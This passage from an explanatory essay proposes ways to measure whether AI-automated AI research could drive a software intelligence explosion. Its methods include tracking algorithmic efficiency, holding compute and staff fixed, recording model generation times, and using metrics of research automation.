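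The most urgent need is for better measurements of efficiency. Tadepalli calculates that, in his model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about a software intelligence explosion, while learning all the other inputs together would resolve 24%.

Research effort is also hard to measure, because it includes people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues would weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending, but companies publish almost nothing about spending on AI systems that do research, which may matter a great deal. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this input accounted for 5% of spending over those months, while efficiency and the other inputs kept tripling every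 year, *r* would be about 0.73 instead of 1.

Knowing which improvements AI finds would also help test whether growth will last. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. An AI system that finds many such improvements will cause a burst of progress that soon ends. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and recommend recording which kinds of algorithms benefit most from AI.

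Holding chips and staff fixed would test the loop more cleanly. A company could give one research group a constant number of people and chips but let it use each new AI model, then record how long each doubling of efficiency takes. If AI gave no help and *r* were 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, so the fourth would take eight times as long as the first. If the group's doublings instead kept taking equally long, that would be striking evidence of a strong loop. The group might still borrow ideas from colleagues with more chips, so the company would have to track where the group's ideas came from.

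Such a trial would go beyond METR's finding at Anthropic, where training compute was still growing, although METR concluded that it had not started growing faster. In an extreme example by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms help only if the training run is large enough to exploit them, so with a fixed stock of chips progress eventually stops. Many past improvements did work best at large scale. But developers may have found those improvements because they were preparing for larger runs, and would have found others if they had expected no new chips. Past data can't show whether progress required larger runs or developers were just looking for improvements that suited them.

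Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate relies on data and assumptions that are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues describe one design, which would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. They admit that this is expensive. A company could lower the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

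Asking about a doubling would tell us little about an explosion. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and only labour increases.

| Increase in labour | Research output if *σ* = 0.5 | Research output if *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Hundredfold | 1.98 | 10 |
| Thousandfold | 2.00 | 32 |

The results are almost the same after labour doubles, so a small trial couldn't tell them apart, but a hundredfold increase would make the difference obvious. Besides costing less than human labour, AI labour makes an increase that large possible, since no company could give one team a hundred times as many human researchers.

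Records of generation times rank lower because shorter cycles don't speed up progress if each one brings a correspondingly smaller gain. Ord calls generation time a neglected parameter, and companies could easily record it.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. The gaps between these dates may not be generation times, because work on one model may have started before the previous one was available to help. A useful record would show when researchers began using each model and when they began using the first model it helped design.

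Whether growth lasts depends on the human share of research mainly after most of the work is automated. A fall from 99% to 74%, as in Anthropic's data, gives little evidence about whether the share can later fall from 1% to 0.1%. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for AI research and its oversight, including how researchers spend their time, how many a company employs, and how much of its research budget goes to capital instead of labour. They warn that none of these tracks automation perfectly. For example, after AI takes over their experiments, researchers might stay just as busy checking the results. The best sign of a lasting bottleneck would be a specific kind of work, such as designing useful evaluations, that AI still couldn't do after several generations of otherwise better models.

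Estimates of the remaining room for improvement come last because they can only rule an explosion out. Even if there is a lot of room, that doesn't show how fast progress will be. Better estimates would still help, since the current ones rely heavily on guesses about the brain. Researchers could keep measuring how much compute it takes to match an old model such as GPT-2. That amount has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the yearly factor fell towards 1 despite continued effort, there would be little room left to run the same AI researchers on fewer chips, although more capable AI researchers might still be possible.

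None of this evidence could prove that growth will last, since *r* could stay constant for ten doublings and still collapse at the eleventh. Success in AI research might also not carry over to other fields.

Good evidence could also arrive late. In the series of ever shorter doublings that Chan and colleagues use, an observer who waited for five doublings before trusting the trend would wait 14 months. The next five doublings would complete the thousandfold rise in about three and a half months.
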